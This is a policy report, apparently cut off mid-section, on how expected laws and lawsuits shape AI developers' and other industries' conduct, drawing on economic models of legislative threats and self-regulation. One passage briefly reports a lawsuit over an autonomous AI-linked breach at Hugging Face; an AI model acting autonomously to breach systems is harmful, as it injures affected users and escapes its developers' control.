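# How expected future regulation changes what AI developers do before any harm occurs

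## How a rule can change conduct before it exists

Companies sometimes change what they do because they expect a new law. A well-known example in AI is the set of safety promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to measures that no US law required, including having independent experts help test their systems before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing reports on what their systems could and could not do.

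The Biden administration presented the promises as a step towards law. It announced in the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. According to the detailed text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intend the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

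It was less clear what the companies hoped to get in return. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described Congress as still gathering information and not close to a national AI law. The firm thought the promises might show lawmakers which rules the industry would support, or might "forestall regulation" by making Congress less inclined to hurry. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, likewise left open whether the promises would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

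The anticipatory effect is a change a firm makes in its conduct because it expects a rule or lawsuit, before that rule or lawsuit exists or is enforced. A firm that expects a limit on some activity may cut back early, or do more of it while it still can.

In reactive regulation, a harm occurs, lawmakers write a rule in response, and firms then change their conduct to comply. When a firm acts on an expected rule, it changes its conduct first, and the harm may never happen. This is attractive where the harm would be very large or impossible to undo. It also makes the effect hard to study, because when it works there may be no accident or statute to examine, only a company that was somewhat more careful than it would otherwise have been.

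Officials can change what firms do without drafting a rule. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) counts any statement or act as a threat of regulation if officials with regulatory power use it to convey that they want a firm to behave differently, even if they never mention the consequence of refusing. In one of his examples, from the 1970s, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission urged American television broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable for children, and they swiftly did. The chairman later testified that he had only been offering some thoughts.

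### Three reasons to act early

A firm may restrain itself to make a new law less likely or milder, which is called forestalling. *Contract Design in the Shadow of Regulation* gives an example from banking, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, was working on a rule about overdrafts. According to the paper, companies adopted better contract terms in anticipation of reform, then used those terms in lobbying to persuade policymakers that the existing rule could serve consumers well enough.

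Voluntary restraint meant to head off regulation only has to satisfy the people who might otherwise legislate. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) found in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* that firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules do disclose more, but mostly just enough to deter the regulator. In many cases deterrence worked only if some firms disclosed more than others, which gives each firm a reason to leave the extra disclosure to its competitors. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a similar criticism of corporate AI ethics, the scholar Wagner's warning against "ethics washing", in which companies offer ethical principles as a soft alternative to binding rules.

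A firm that prepares for a rule, rather than trying to forestall it, expects the rule to come and wants to be ready. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a clear case. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, with civil penalties that the state's Attorney General can seek (Morrison Foerster, 2025). For the three months in between, the law was certain but not yet in force, and developers could no longer forestall it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a client note from those months, advised developers to work out whether the law covered them, consider preparing the risk-management framework it calls for, and develop procedures for reporting serious safety incidents. The note is evidence of what lawyers recommended, but it doesn't show whether developers followed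 the advice.

Firms can also prepare for a rule without complying with it early. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023) studied banks during the long negotiation of Basel III, an international set of rules on bank capital and liquidity, in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*. They found evidence that the affected banks lobbied against the proposal and changed their financial reporting and business models so that less of it would apply to them. A regulator might welcome only some of those changes.

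The remaining reason is precaution against liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts usually settle liability after the harm occurs, but a firm that expects to be sued may take more care beforehand. It can expect this without any new statute, since courts apply existing law to new products. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse the company. Duball also cites Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, in which the company warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and pointed to uncertainty about which laws cover harms from chatbots. The warning shows that Anthropic expects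 lawsuits, but not whether that expectation has changed any of its safety decisions.

A single act can serve all of these purposes. A published safety test might reassure a senator, satisfy a later statute and help to show a court that the developer took reasonable care. But the motives lead to different conduct when circumstances change. Suppose Congress passed a binding AI safety law that would take effect in a year. A developer that had restrained itself only to prevent such a law would no longer have a reason to, and might relax until the deadline. One that was preparing to comply would speed up. A developer worried about lawsuits would act much as before, unless the new law changed what courts count as reasonable care. Now suppose instead that Congress gave up on AI safety legislation for good. Developers would have no reason to forestall a law or prepare for one, and only the fear of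 lawsuits would still restrain them.

### Who is involved

This report mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers have had to define the term more exactly. Where the White House promises mentioned particular models, they covered only systems more powerful than the most advanced ones of the day, a threshold that moves as the technology improves. California's SB 53 uses a fixed threshold, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains: a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later modifications such as fine-tuning. A developer can therefore often tell in advance whether a planned model will fall under the law, which makes preparing easier.

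Legislators in Congress and the states create the expectation of regulation by holding hearings and circulating drafts as well as by passing laws. As of December 2026, they are doing much of this work. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches, a new Congress due in January, and a poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The weight a developer gives such signals depends on their credibility, meaning how strongly it believes that lawmakers will enact the rule, keep it and enforce it.

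Agencies usually write the detailed rules under a statute. In the United States, they normally have to publish a proposal and take public comments before they can make a rule final. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) traced nearly 43,000 federal proposals since 1995. About two in three became final rules, after an average of 21 months. Agencies withdrew the rest after an average of 41 months. Firms can therefore see many rules coming long in advance, but they can't be sure that a proposed rule will be adopted.

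Courts decide who pays after harm has occurred. Investors can't make rules, but they can make a future cost affect a developer now. If they expect the developer to lose a large lawsuit in three years, they may pay less for its shares today.

### Why the speed of AI progress matters

A future penalty can restrain a developer only if the developer thinks it will arrive in time to matter. For most industries this is a safe assumption. Some AI researchers doubt it holds for AI, because they think a fast takeoff is possible, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or a few years, too quickly for ordinary lawmaking. The usual argument is that AI systems able to do the work of human researchers would speed up research, including research on better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that such systems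 would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In a slow takeoff, AI's abilities would grow steadily and more manageably. A textbook from the AI safety centre CeSIA suggests that this might look like economic growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year before a further acceleration, and says the main advantage is that people would have time to notice problems and adjust. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the case for OpenAI's strategy without endorsing it, similarly argues that governance could keep pace with what AI can do.

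The figures from Chang and colleagues give a rough sense of the mismatch. If a takeoff lasted one year and an agency proposed a rule on the first day, the final rule would arrive, on an average federal timetable, about nine months after the takeoff ended. A developer that expected this might reasonably give the rule little weight. The comparison is crude, because SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, and a law already in force when a takeoff began would avoid this delay, although enforcing it would still take time. Still, the mismatch explains why the anticipatory effect, which is well documented in slower industries, may not carry over to frontier AI. It also explains why a developer's private forecast of AI progress can matter as much as its forecast of what Congress will do.

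### What would count as evidence

Firms have other reasons to be careful. A reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, large clients may insist on testing, and some executives believe their products are dangerous. To attribute a change in conduct to an expected rule, researchers would want to see that conduct changes when the expectation changes and these other motives stay the same.

Chang and colleagues come fairly close to this for American companies in general. They used a computer model to sort federal proposals into 100 topics, then measured how much each topic came up in a company's conference calls with investors. This let them estimate how many pending proposals concerned each company at each point in time. They compared each company with itself over time, allowing for industry trends, company size and the burden of existing rules, among other things. Companies had higher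 overhead costs, lower profits and less capital investment when more relevant proposals were pending.

The effects on costs and profits were larger when a proposal was more likely to become final or when the agency had classed it as significant. This is the most persuasive evidence, because customers or reputation seem unlikely to produce that pattern. The fall in investment seems to have a somewhat different cause. It was greatest when proposals were unusual for the agency making them, which suggests that managers were waiting until they faced less uncertainty. The main limitation for AI safety is that the study's measure of overhead doesn't distinguish better safeguards from more lawyers.

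Expected regulation does not always change conduct in advance. *Anticipatory Effects of Regulation in Open Access* examines a major California groundwater law whose limits on pumping do not yet bind. It compares pairs of neighbouring water agencies that face different future restrictions but are presumably similar in many other ways. The differences in future restrictions had no effect on current pumping or on investment in water-intensive uses. This may be because water users have high private discount rates, meaning they value income now so much more than income later that a distant limit hardly affects their decisions. A frontier AI developer racing its rivals could plausibly discount future rules in the same way.

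Frontier AI has no such tidy pairs, because there are few developers and any federal law would reach most of them at once. Researchers instead have to look for moments when the expected rule changed and little else did, such as a veto or an election, or compare models just above and just below a legal threshold like California's. The 2023 promises alone do not isolate the effect of expected regulation. Several committed the companies to little, including a pledge to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and either a small chance of legislation or the prospect of good publicity could justify such a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies' public conduct against their promises, which helps to establish whether they followed through but not why.

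A similar episode in September 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. About two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits, with no announced means of enforcement. This sequence is consistent with the companies trying to forestall regulation. But Duball notes that President Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so the threat may not have looked very credible to the companies. The Hugging Face breach had also made AI security a public issue by then, so the companies would have had reason to reassure their customers even without a Senate bill.

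## How the threat of a law leads firms to restrain themselves

Whether the Senate bill could have led AI companies to sign the September 2026 pact depends on how likely they thought the bill was to pass and how much they thought signing would lower its chances. Economists and legal scholars have modeled how such estimates should affect a firm's conduct, mostly for polluting industries. The models are simple, and some of their assumptions fit AI poorly, but they show fairly exactly when a threatened law gives firms a reason to restrain themselves.

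### What makes a threat work

A legislative threat is a signal that lawmakers will impose a rule unless firms change their conduct. In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2006) set out a general theory of such threats and illustrated it with ten case studies. Lawmakers who make a threat also implicitly promise to drop the legislation if firms comply. Complying is therefore a kind of informal bargain, in which lawmakers give up using their power on one issue and firms give up some freedom.

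Halfteck's theory covers explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats. A senator makes an explicit threat if she tells AI developers that she will introduce a licensing bill unless they let outside experts test their models. If she only holds a hearing on licensing and asks pointed questions about testing, the threat is implicit. A threat is anticipatory when developers act before any lawmaker has threatened them because they can see that one probably will, perhaps because of a recent accident.

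A threat changes firms' conduct only if they believe the lawmaker means it (the theory's credibility condition) and think the law is likely enough to pass (its effectiveness condition). A determined senator with no allies might meet only the first condition, while a committee chair who has the votes but often bluffs meets only the second. In a broader sense, credibility includes both conditions, as well as whether the law would last and be enforced.

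Firms have some reason to suspect a bluff, because passing a law takes time and uses up a lawmaker's favours. Halfteck considers three things that might persuade them the threat is real: a prior commitment by the lawmaker, a reputation for carrying out threats, or an emotional motive, such as anger, for going ahead despite the drawbacks. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, makes a similar point about regulators, who may hope never to impose the controls they threaten but must be prepared to do so for the threat to be credible.

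### When restraint pays

Suppose that a programme of self-restraint would cost a firm c. The firm thinks a law has probability p0 of passing if it does nothing and p1 if it runs the programme, and it expects the law to cost it L. If it cares only about money, and has no other reason to run the programme, it should do so when

c < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose an AI developer expects a proposed law to cost it $2 billion and thinks a $150 million testing programme would cut the chance of that law from 50 to 40 per cent. The programme would save it an expected $200 million (10 per cent of $2 billion), or $50 million after paying for the testing. If the programme cut the chance only to 45 per cent, the expected saving would be $100 million, less than the cost of the testing, and the developer would do better to skip the programme and accept the higher chance of the law.

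A developer's incentive to forestall a law by restraining itself depends on how much it thinks restraint would change the chance of that law. If it thinks the chance is 95 per cent or 5 per cent whatever it does, it has no reason to try, though at 95 per cent it may well want to prepare. Firms facing the same proposed law may also react differently because they disagree about how much lawmakers will notice or care about their restraint.

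The condition needs adjusting in a few common situations. Forestalling can make a law milder as well as less likely. If the programme left the chance at 50 per cent but persuaded lawmakers to write a law costing $1.6 billion instead of $2 billion, the developer would again save an expected $200 million. Money spent on restraint may also count towards complying with the law if it passes anyway. In the original example, if the law would have required the whole $150 million of spending, the developer would have a 40 per cent chance of recovering it, which is worth another $60 million. The calculation also leaves out delay, which matters a great deal to a developer that expects a fast takeoff.

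Firms also try to influence the chance that a law passes. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modelled that chance as the outcome of a lobbying contest between an environmental group and a group of polluters. A firm in that position can spend its money on restraint or lobbying, depending on which reduces the threat more per dollar.

### Making a deal with a regulator

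The calculation is simplest when a regulator can promise a firm that nobody will pursue a law if the firm meets a voluntary standard. Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled this kind of deal in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. The firm accepts if meeting the standard costs it no more than the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the chance that the law would otherwise pass. A developer facing a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cost it $2 billion would accept any standard costing up to $1 billion.

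The regulator also won't accept a deal worth less to society than the expected value of leaving the matter to the legislature. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of economics lecture slides, includes an exercise that shows the range of deals both sides would accept. A cement firm can cut pollution by an amount a, which brings society benefits of 100a − a²/2. Each unit costs the firm 20 under a law but 10 under an agreement, because an agreement lets it choose its own methods. If there is no agreement, the legislature has a 50 per cent chance of passing the best available law. The answers printed on the slides don't follow from these figures, but the correct ones are easy to work out.

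The best law would require a cut of 80 units, the point where the benefit of cutting one more unit has fallen to its cost of 20. This would cost the firm 1,600. If the law has an even chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 800, so the firm will accept any agreement that costs up to that amount. Voluntary cuts cost 10 per unit, so 800 covers 80 units. For society, the law would be worth 3,200 after costs, so an even chance of it is worth 1,600, the same as an agreement to cut 20 units. Both sides would therefore gain from any agreement between 20 and 80 units. If the chance of a law were 25 per cent, the range would fall to between about 9 and 40.

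Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and that a likelier law generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but the exercise suggests it may fall short if the regulator bargains badly. With a 50 per cent chance of a law, such a regulator could settle for a quarter of what the law would have required and still do no worse than if it had refused to negotiate.

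An agreement may appeal to both sides even if it is no cheaper per unit than a law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) presents a model in which both the firm and the regulator prefer a guaranteed, moderate standard to a gamble between a strict law and no law. The regulator also saves the effort of getting a law through the legislature.

Fleckinger and Glachant treat the regulator's commitment as the main difference between an agreement and pure self-regulation, since a firm that acts unilaterally gets no commitment in return. The promises that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were not quite an agreement in this sense, because the administration still meant to pursue legislation.

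### Doing enough to prevent a campaign

Firms may restrain themselves without any deal because they hope to keep an issue out of politics altogether. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game between a polluting industry and consumers who buy its products but dislike its pollution. It has three stages:

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
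2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to inform themselves and agree on a strategy. If they pay it, they and the firms both lobby the government, which may require further cuts.
3. The firms compete in the market, with whatever pollution controls they now have.

The firms can predict whether consumers will campaign. Consumers will do so only if they value the extra cuts they expect to win more than the cost of organising and lobbying. Every voluntary cut leaves less to win, so the firms can try to cut just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

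How much firms must cut voluntarily to forestall a law depends on what it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers won't campaign even against firms that do nothing, so the firms do nothing. At somewhat lower costs, firms have to make some voluntary cuts, and these grow as organising gets cheaper. If organising becomes very cheap, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, in which case they abandon voluntary cuts and spend on lobbying instead. In this version of the model, firms forestall laws only when organising costs are in a middle range.

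The range always has an upper limit but not always a lower one. Maxwell and colleagues show that even when organising is free, firms can profitably forestall consumers who expect to spend enough on lobbying. Where there is a lower limit, a modest government subsidy for consumer advocates could turn an empty threat into a real one, but a generous subsidy could lead firms to give up on self-restraint. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their model in American data on toxic releases.

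A serious AI accident or a well-staffed advocacy group would presumably make it easier for the public to organise for a law. By this reasoning, either one should lead developers to restrain themselves more, unless they conclude that no amount of restraint they can afford would satisfy the public.

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. But Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that raising the chance of a law can reduce voluntary action. In their model, an environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law that would require a pollution cut of 0.5. Any cut costs the industry the square of its size, so the law would cost it 0.25. If campaigning costs the group 0.05, their equations give the following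 results.

| Chance that the law passes if the group campaigns | Voluntary cut needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that cut to the industry | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 (no campaign) | Nothing |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Restrains itself |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Nothing, and risks the law |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Restrains itself |

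At 15 per cent, a campaign is barely worthwhile for the group, so a small cut is enough to prevent one. At 90 per cent, the industry has to cut nearly as much as the law would require, but it does so because the law is almost certain otherwise. At 50 per cent, it would still have to make most of that cut, and it prefers to risk the law, which may well fail. The industry restrains itself in this middle range too if campaigning is expensive enough for the group (above about 0.074 on the same scale).

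Lyon and Maxwell also looked at industries that don't know how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Such an industry sometimes restrains itself more than it would if it knew, because it wants to deter even a group that can campaign cheaply. They suggest this could explain why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. The same explanation might fit the AI companies that signed the September 2026 pact.

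### Whether the public gains

Firms forestall a law only when they gain by doing so. Maxwell and colleagues found that under certain conditions consumers gain too. This is less obvious, because forestalling a law would seem to deprive the public of the protection it would have given.

If firms make some voluntary cuts and consumers campaign anyway, consumers end up better off than if they had campaigned against firms that had done nothing, because total cuts are larger and consumers spend less on lobbying. If consumers decide not to campaign after the voluntary cuts, they must be at least as well off as if they had, since they could have chosen to. Either way, they are better off than they would have been without self-restraint, when they would have campaigned against firms that had done nothing.

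This depends on the claim that voluntary cuts put consumers in a stronger position if they do campaign. Maxwell and colleagues can prove the claim only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. They also assume that consumers can see what the firms have done and that the firms cannot undo it, as when a factory has built cleaner equipment into its production line. AI safety measures often meet neither condition. Outsiders can't easily check how carefully a developer tested a model, and a developer can withdraw a published policy much more easily than a factory can remove equipment. If developers can relax their safety measures once a campaign has broken up, the public may have to organise again.

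Maxwell and colleagues compare firms' self-restraint with the law that lobbying would otherwise have produced. They show that this law would be weaker than the public interest requires, because each consumer has little reason to contribute to a campaign that benefits everyone. Self-restraint that forestalls the law can leave pollution even further from the ideal level and still make consumers better off, because it spares them the cost of lobbying.

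Fleckinger and Glachant reach a less favourable conclusion for cases where the regulator could have negotiated an agreement. In their model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, for instance by gathering evidence for legislators, and works harder the more there is to gain. A firm that makes a modest cut early leaves less to gain, so the regulator puts in less effort, a law becomes less likely, and the firm can hold out for a weaker agreement. Early self-restraint makes society worse off when the regulator would otherwise have struck a good deal, but better off when the regulator's only other option was a law. This result depends on the regulator being able to affect how likely a law is. When Fleckinger and Glachant assumed that it could affect only how strict the law would be, self-restraint made no difference to welfare.

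Hansen (1997) modelled how negotiated agreements come about and could not rule out that some would raise the industry's costs and reduce social welfare.

Halfteck has a different objection to legislative threats, which is that a successful threat changes conduct without a vote, so the lawmaker who makes it may not need a majority. There is also no bill for the president to veto or statute for courts to review. A single committee chair could in principle obtain from AI developers something that most of Congress would reject. Halfteck accepts that threats can control conduct better than ordinary legislation in complex, fast-changing areas, but he thinks the long-run damage to constitutional government always outweighs this benefit. He would prefer laws that focus on outcomes or risks, take effect after a delay and expire under set conditions. This damage to constitutional government is hard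 to measure, and readers who worry more about AI accidents than about informal lawmaking may weigh it differently. But his objection applies even when the firms and the public are both satisfied with the result.

### Why firms may leave it to each other

Much of the reasoning so far treats an industry as a single firm. When several firms face the same threat, each has a reason to free-ride, because it benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself.

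Suppose five AI developers each expect a law with a 50 per cent chance of passing to cost them $2 billion if it passes. Each could run a $150 million safety programme that would cut the chance of the law by 2 percentage points. One programme would save the developer running it an expected $40 million, far less than the programme costs. It would also save each of the other four $40 million at no cost to them. The table shows how much better or worse off one developer would be than if nobody acted.

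| Number of other developers running a programme | Result if this developer runs one | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$110m | $0 |
| 2 | −$30m | +$80m |
| 4 | +$50m | +$160m |

If all five developers run a programme, the chance of the law falls to 40 per cent and each is $50 million better off than if none did. But each developer is $110 million better off not running one, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, none runs a programme and each misses out on the $50 million.

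The problem is less severe when one firm has much more at stake. A developer that expected the law to cost it $8 billion would save $160 million by running its own programme, so it would do so even if nobody else did. Its smaller rivals could then benefit too. This is one possible reason why a developer might be conspicuously more careful than the rest.

Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. In the three-stage model, too, firms can forestall a campaign in fewer circumstances when they can't coordinate. They still succeed when the restraint needed is small enough that each firm will do its share, knowing that the campaign will go ahead otherwise. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition law should generally allow firms to coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts.

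Whether free-riding defeats restraint altogether depends a good deal on the form of the threat. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) studied a regulator that sets a target for a whole industry and will tax every firm if the industry misses it. In their simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100, and the regulator wants total emissions of 16. If the firms don't meet this target voluntarily, a tax will bring each down to 8 units and leave it with $64. If both take part in the voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8 units, pays no tax and earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other changes nothing and earns $100.

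Each firm would prefer that the other make the cut. But a firm that expects its rival to do nothing earns more by making the whole cut itself ($84) than by letting the tax take effect ($64). The likely outcome is that one firm acts, the other free-rides and the industry meets its target. Dawson and Segerson prove that with any number of identical firms there is always a stable outcome of this kind, in which just enough firms take part for it to be worthwhile for them. Sometimes there is also a stable outcome in which no firm takes part. With a target of 12 instead of 16, for example, a firm acting alone would earn only $36, the same as under the tax needed to meet that target.

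The five AI developers would be in a similar position if lawmakers made their threat conditional on a definite result. Suppose the chance of the law fell by the full 10 points if at least four developers ran programmes, and did not fall at all otherwise. If four ran programmes, each would save $150 million by dropping out but lose $200 million, so it would stay in. The fifth would free-ride. Running no programmes would also be stable, since one alone would achieve nothing, so the developers would need some way to assure each other that enough of them would take part. Signing promises together, as they did at the White House, may help, although a signature doesn't prove that a rival will follow through. Still, a lawmaker who names a clear condition for the whole industry seems likely to get more restraint than one who expresses general concern.

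Free-riding matters more for AI than for the pollution in these models. A factory that cuts its emissions by twice as much makes up for another that cuts nothing, so Dawson and Segerson count the cost of free-riding as wasted money. In their example, the two firms together earn $184 instead of the $192 they would have earned by splitting the work equally. But careful testing by four AI developers does not make a fifth developer's model any safer. Testing by those four might be enough to satisfy Congress and still leave the public exposed to the risks of the fifth developer's untested model.

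### When restraint attracts attention

Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that can restrain itself cheaply takes a risk by showing how low its costs are. If it does little, like the rest of its industry, it reduces the chance of regulation only somewhat, but it can still ask for flexibility if regulation comes. Doing a great deal reduces the chance further, but regulators may conclude that the firm can afford to do more and target it for strict enforcement.

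In the earlier example, a $150 million programme cut the chance of a $2 billion law from 50 to 40 per cent, saving the developer an expected $200 million. Suppose the programme also convinced regulators that the developer could meet a stricter standard, so that the law would cost it $2.2 billion if passed. The expected cost of the law would then fall from $1 billion to only $880 million, a saving of $120 million, which is less than the programme costs. A developer that has found a cheap way to test its models thoroughly may therefore have a reason not to disclose it, even though lawmakers would find that information especially useful.

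Firms may also invest too little in safety because they can't charge others for the full benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a collective-action problem between an AI provider and its business customers. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes. The provider can make the model safer for all of them at once, but it recovers the expense only through access fees, which it negotiates with each agency separately. Each negotiation gives it only part of the improvement's value, so it may invest less than would be best for the provider and agencies together. The agencies would collectively pay for more safety, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so.

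As with the five developers, a single firm bears the cost of a benefit that many share, though the agencies want to avoid accidents rather than a law. Rivalry among the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for the provider's safety work would not reduce total investment, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market, and that a subsidy to the provider might also help. These results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks, so they apply better to a misleading chatbot than to the dangers that lead legislators to talk about blocking unsafe models.

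## What other industries did under threat of regulation

Companies threatened with a new law have often promised to restrain themselves. In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this as an effort to avoid legal restrictions. The e-cigarette maker JUUL restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours, which Malhotra (2019) interprets as an attempt to prevent a broader ban.

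It is harder to show that the threat of regulation made companies cleaner or safer, because that requires measuring what they did and estimating what they would have done without the threat. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the late 1980s and 1990s, when American factories had to start reporting their releases of toxic chemicals.

### Toxic releases in the American states

A model by Maxwell and colleagues predicts that firms will usually cut pollution more where the public can more easily organise to push for a law. They tested this on seventeen toxic chemicals that they say no regulation yet limited. Factories' releases of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992.

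Nobody can observe a threat of regulation directly, so the researchers used as a proxy the number of people per thousand in each state who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. These members presumably care about pollution, and they already have an organisation that can campaign. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. The researchers compared it with how much of the chemicals the main polluting industries released per dollar of goods they shipped, so that a state would not look clean merely because it had few factories.

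A direct comparison could still mislead, because pollution may affect membership. People in a dirty state might join conservation groups in protest, or people who care about the environment might move to cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore made their estimate in two stages:

1. They predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, including its population, its level of education and how it voted in the 1988 presidential election.
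2. They compared releases with this predicted membership instead of the actual figure.

Factory emissions are unlikely to have changed how many residents had degrees or voted Republican, so the predicted figure should be largely free of the reverse effect. But the method also assumes that education and voting affect releases only through membership, which is doubtful because a state with more graduates might also attract newer factories.

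Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a reduction in releases per dollar of about 5 per cent of the average. Among states that started out equally dirty, those with more members also made larger cuts over the period. Montana was the only state where the rate of releases did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that campaigning was still too difficult for the public there, and point out that a single copper company had dominated the state's politics for decades.

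These results explain differences between states better than they explain the national decline. Membership would have had to rise by nearly eight members per thousand, more than three times its average level, to account alone for a 40 per cent fall in the average state. Most of the decline appears in the estimates as a general downward trend. A growing threat of federal law could have contributed to that trend, but so could better technology. The estimate also assumes that a greater threat always changes firms' behaviour in the same direction, so it could not have detected the middle range in which Lyon and Maxwell expect firms to give up on restraint.

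### Whether disclosure did the work

The main rival explanation is a disclosure law that Congress passed in 1986. It required factories above a certain size to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, and the government published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989. Companies may have cut their releases because neighbours and investors could now see the figures.

Maxwell and colleagues cite two studies that suggest investors did respond. Hamilton (1995) found that companies reporting releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

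Maxwell and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory, because publishing the figures made it easier for the public to learn about pollution and so made a campaign for regulation more likely. But a company worried only about its share price would have cut its releases even if further regulation had been impossible. Comparing trends before and after disclosure might help separate the two explanations, but there are no figures from before 1987.

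The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may also have influenced companies when it asked them in February 1991 to cut releases of the same seventeen chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join this 33/50 programme or missing its targets. Between 1991 and 1994, emissions of the seventeen chemicals fell by 42 per cent, while emissions of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 per cent. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal limits were coming.

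Progress towards the programme's targets is weaker evidence, because the EPA measured it from 1988 and so counted cuts that companies had made in the three years before it asked for any. The comparison with other chemicals avoids this problem, but the agency had picked the seventeen because it considered them important, and companies may have had other reasons to deal with those first.

Public pressure probably led factories to release less pollution, and the prospect of regulation was probably part of that pressure, though how large a part is unclear. When the companies made these cuts, a law already required them to disclose their pollution.

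### A promise that nobody enforced

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt.

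According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, some people argue that the programme began as a defensive move to "head off an avalanche of regulation". This fits a pattern Jennifer Nash describes in a National Academies volume, in which trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

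The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association had not expelled any company for falling short, partly because competition law often limits how far an industry can punish its own members.

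King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government figures from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996.

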